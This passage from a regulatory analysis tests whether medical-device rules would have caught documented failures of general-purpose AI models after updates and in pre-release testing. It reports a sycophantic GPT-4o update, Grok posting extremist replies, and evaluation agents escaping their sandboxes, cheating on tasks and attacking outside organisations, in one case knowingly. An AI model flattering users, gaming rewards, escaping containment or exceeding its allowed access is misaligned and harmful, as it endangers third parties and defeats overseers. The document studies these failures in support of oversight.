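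It also leaves a gap when no company makes the combined product. Suppose a hospital buys an agent that summarises records from one company and an agent that drafts orders from another, and lets both write to the same patient file. Each has passed its own tests. If the first starts copying old findings forward to save effort, and the hospital's automatic checks accept the result, the second could learn from the file that copying is accepted practice. Neither maker tested the pair, and each could reasonably say that the other's product was outside its intended use. In the sepsis experiment, the most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with an agent responsible for the whole system and authorised to change any part of it. In this hospital, no company has that responsibility, and neither the IMDRF's table nor the FDA's grid assigns it to anyone.

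## Failures of general-purpose models after updates and before release

Companies that run general-purpose models change them often and without asking a regulator first. Some have published accounts of changes that went wrong, and of tests that went wrong before a model was released. Four questions help to show whether the medical rules would have made a difference in these cases:

1. Would the IMDRF's two-factor table have put the product in a high category?
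2. Would a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) have listed the change?
3. Would the plan's acceptance tests have measured the property that failed?
4. Would monitoring have caught the failure sooner?

### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, making it clearly more sycophantic, or eager to please. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

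OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The FDA asks device makers to assess planned changes in combination because of effects like this.

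The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in an A/B test, where the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction. That reaction was weak evidence about sycophancy, because OpenAI's A/B tests measure approval partly through thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn.

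On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI responded to users' feedback and its own monitoring by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. It began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday and finished about 24 hours later, so the fault lasted roughly five days. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

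OpenAI also acknowledged that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. How people used ChatGPT had changed, but its release tests still focused on other things.

### Old instructions in Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler, sometimes unprompted. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code Grok relied on had brought back outdated instructions at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. xAI noticed the bad replies the next morning and disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours.

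xAI then ran experiments to find out which instructions were responsible, and identified three lines. They told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its reply engaging. Under an extremist post, the last two amount to an instruction to join in. Yet a reviewer who read all three lines in a change request could easily have passed them. Engadget's account mentions no test that the update had to pass before release. xAI deleted the old code and published the new system prompt.

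This explanation may be incomplete. A few days before the failure, xAI had told Grok in its public instructions to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). According to Maginative, Musk wrote after the failure that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but that too much garbage was coming from the foundation model. If he was right, deleting the three lines removed a trigger but left the underlying tendency in place. A maker in that position would have to retest the model and its instructions together whenever either changed.

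### Worse answers with no intended change to the model

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the complaints looked like normal variation at first. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models.

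| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% at the peak on 31 August | Fix on 4 September, complete everywhere by 18 September |
| A wrong setting on one type of server | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | Reversed by 2 September |
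| New code exposed a bug in a compiler, which translates programs for a particular chip | 25–26 August | The model sometimes failed to consider the most likely next token | Reversed between 4 and 12 September for the two models most clearly affected |

The first fault became much worse on 29 August, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it spreads requests across servers. Complaints jumped that day, but nobody connected them to the change. Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed all three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which the faults appeared.

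A device maker that used Claude could easily have missed the first fault for more than three weeks, because its tests would rarely have caught it early on. The maker in the change plan section tested 200 cases a night, expected errors in 2% of them and investigated if it found 10 or more. If half of the misrouted requests led to an error, which is probably too pessimistic, this test would have raised an alarm on about one night in 40 when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and almost every night when 16% were.

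The fault also affected users unevenly, which the averages hid. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up messages tended to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted in Anthropic's coding tool. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted never exceeded 0.18%. Two device makers using the same model could have had very different problems depending on where they bought access.

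Outsiders also had to rely on Anthropic for the size of the problem. On 9 September, the company wrote on its status page that the longest-running fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, as Willison (2025) noted at the time in *Anthropic status*. The 16% figure came out eight days later. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

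### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from spring 2026, involving three changes to the product around the models.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long Claude Code reasons before it answers, because long delays made the program seem frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at the new setting, which the company accepted in exchange for speed. Users disagreed with that tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

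On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to delete old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude repeatedly lost the reasoning behind its earlier actions. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic staff. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

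On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt to keep replies short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. When the company later removed lines from the prompt one by one and used a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The three problems lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. Each affected different users at different times, so the reports were again hard to tell from normal variation at first. Anthropic says that specific examples sent in by users made it possible to find the causes. Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing it straight away. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's account doesn't verify every claim in this analysis. Still, programmers could check the product because they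 had detailed logs of its work, which patients talking to a chatbot usually wouldn't have.

InfoQ also reports that Anthropic's staff used different builds of Claude Code from its customers. This supports the FDA's insistence on testing the finished device as configured for users. The short-reply instruction illustrates a different problem, which is that small drops in performance take many test tasks to detect. Suppose the old version solves 80% of tasks and the new one 77%. If a company tests each version on separate tasks, it needs about 3,200 tasks per version for a 90% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

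### Agents that left their test environments

Customers encountered all of the failures described so far. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures that happened while they were testing models and that affected other organisations.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests of how well the company's models could attack computer systems. The models had fewer safeguards than released products. They bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and reached parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible.

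The agents were largely trying to cheat by finding the answers to their tasks. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in messages they weren't supposed to be able to send each other. In Vaid's experiments, described in the previous section, agents also cheated when a faulty test left them no honest way to succeed.

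OpenAI had early warnings in late May, when an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing. The leaders who handled the outage didn't know how significant the earlier signs were. Within about a week of the outage, agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI had a security alert on 19 July, connected it to the intrusion the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. It then locked away the research model's weights, delayed some training runs, tightened the isolation of its tests and put more computing into monitoring models' reasoning.

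The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model had gained access to the real systems of outside organisations in six of these runs. Three organisations were affected in total, and the earliest incidents dated from April. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfigured environment at a testing partner provided it. Claude mostly believed the real systems were part of the exercise.

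The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued its attack. Mythos 5 suspected they were but convinced itself otherwise, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the open internet connection but less so for Opus 4.7 continuing its attack.

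Anthropic started its review on 23 July, stopped all such tests the same day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The two organisations it had reached by the time of its report hadn't noticed anything. The company thinks real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Small random samples would not have helped, because with six such runs in 141,006, a reviewer who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one.

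### Does the EU's research exemption cover such tests?

*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reports that the European Commission was already in talks with both companies by 31 July. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Among other things, the AI Office wants to know whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

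The main legal obstacle is Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development of AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", as quoted by the AI safety group Apollo Research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, also excludes models used for research before they go on the market. The duty to report serious incidents begins once a model is on the market, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that OpenAI's research model was never on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

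The Commission may have other arguments. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI must also protect the models it has on the market and their infrastructure, so the Commission could ask whether agents loose in OpenAI's research systems put those models at risk. Apollo Research reads the exemption as covering only the time before any deployment, including deployment inside the company. The exemption might therefore no longer apply if OpenAI had already put the research model to work internally, although Apollo Research considers the law on internal use of general-purpose models uncertain.

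The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase seems to describe planned trials outside the laboratory, so it doesn't fit an accidental escape well. On the text alone, the companies have the better argument about reporting incidents with unreleased models. Their argument about risk assessment is weaker, because managing the risks of the models it sells may require a provider to consider what its testing could do to others.

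As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal investigations. Stanciuc relays Bloomberg's report that it could do so in December, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

OpenAI did file an EU incident report in September about a separate episode, in which its agents took over a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the voluntary code of practice allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm, but has no obvious deadline for agents that behave in unintended ways without demonstrable harm. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have laws requiring developers to report critical safety incidents, but LawAI calls it "far from clear" whether the Hugging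 Face breach triggered mandatory disclosure.

### The four questions applied to each case

The answers below are judgements made with hindsight, and another reader could reasonably change several of them.

| Case | High category in the two-factor table? | Change listed in a PCCP? | Failed property in the acceptance tests? | Caught sooner by monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | No | Partly: a plan could list training on user ratings | No: OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy | Perhaps by a day |
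| Grok, 2025 | No | No: xAI restored the old instructions by accident | Probably, if the tests included replies to extremist posts | Yes, by hours |
| Claude servers, 2025 | No | No: Anthropic intended no change to the model | No: a test before each model update would not have run | Yes, but perhaps only after 29 August |
| Claude Code, 2026 | No | Two of the three changes | Partly: broader tests later caught the effect of the short-reply instruction | Yes, by days or weeks |
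| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | No | No: the model was not an authorised product | No: the tests measured skill at attacking systems | Yes, by weeks |
| Anthropic's agents, 2026 | No | No: the fault was in the test environment | No, for the same reason | Yes, by up to three months |

The first column is the same throughout because none of these products had a declared medical purpose. If a company had sold GPT-4o as support for suicidal patients, it would have fallen into category III or IV of the two-factor table, and a regulator that used the categories could have demanded strong evidence before the first release. But the April update would not have changed the category.

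A change plan would have been most useful for deliberate changes. If OpenAI had needed permission for any significant change outside its plan, it would have had to justify the new reward signal to someone outside the company. The requirement would not have helped with Grok's old instructions or Anthropic's server faults, because neither xAI nor Anthropic knew it was making a change that needed permission.

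The third column is the most vulnerable to hindsight, since anyone can design a test for a fault they already know about. The FDA's 2026 proposals deserve some credit because the agency published them without reference to these cases, yet they include tests for reassuring people too readily and for winning too much trust. A medical chatbot with GPT-4o's fault might well have failed those tests. The proposals include no test that matches the agents' behaviour as closely, although the tests for agents do cover stopping for human approval before irreversible steps.

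Monitoring comes out best, but that assumes somebody acts on what it finds. People at OpenAI saw warning signs in May, and Anthropic saw complaints jump on 29 August, but both companies took time to work out what the signs meant. Küsters similarly distinguishes being able to spot a problem in one transcript of a model's written reasoning from raising a useful alert across millions of them.

These cases can't show how often updates fail. Companies rarely report on updates that worked, and some may not disclose failures. Anthropic accounts for half the cases in the table partly because it publishes detailed postmortems, and its three agent incidents might have stayed unknown if OpenAI's disclosure hadn't led it to look. The best available count comes from OpenAI, which had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If exactly one of the five failed,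 the 95% confidence interval for the underlying failure rate would run from under 1% to about 72%.
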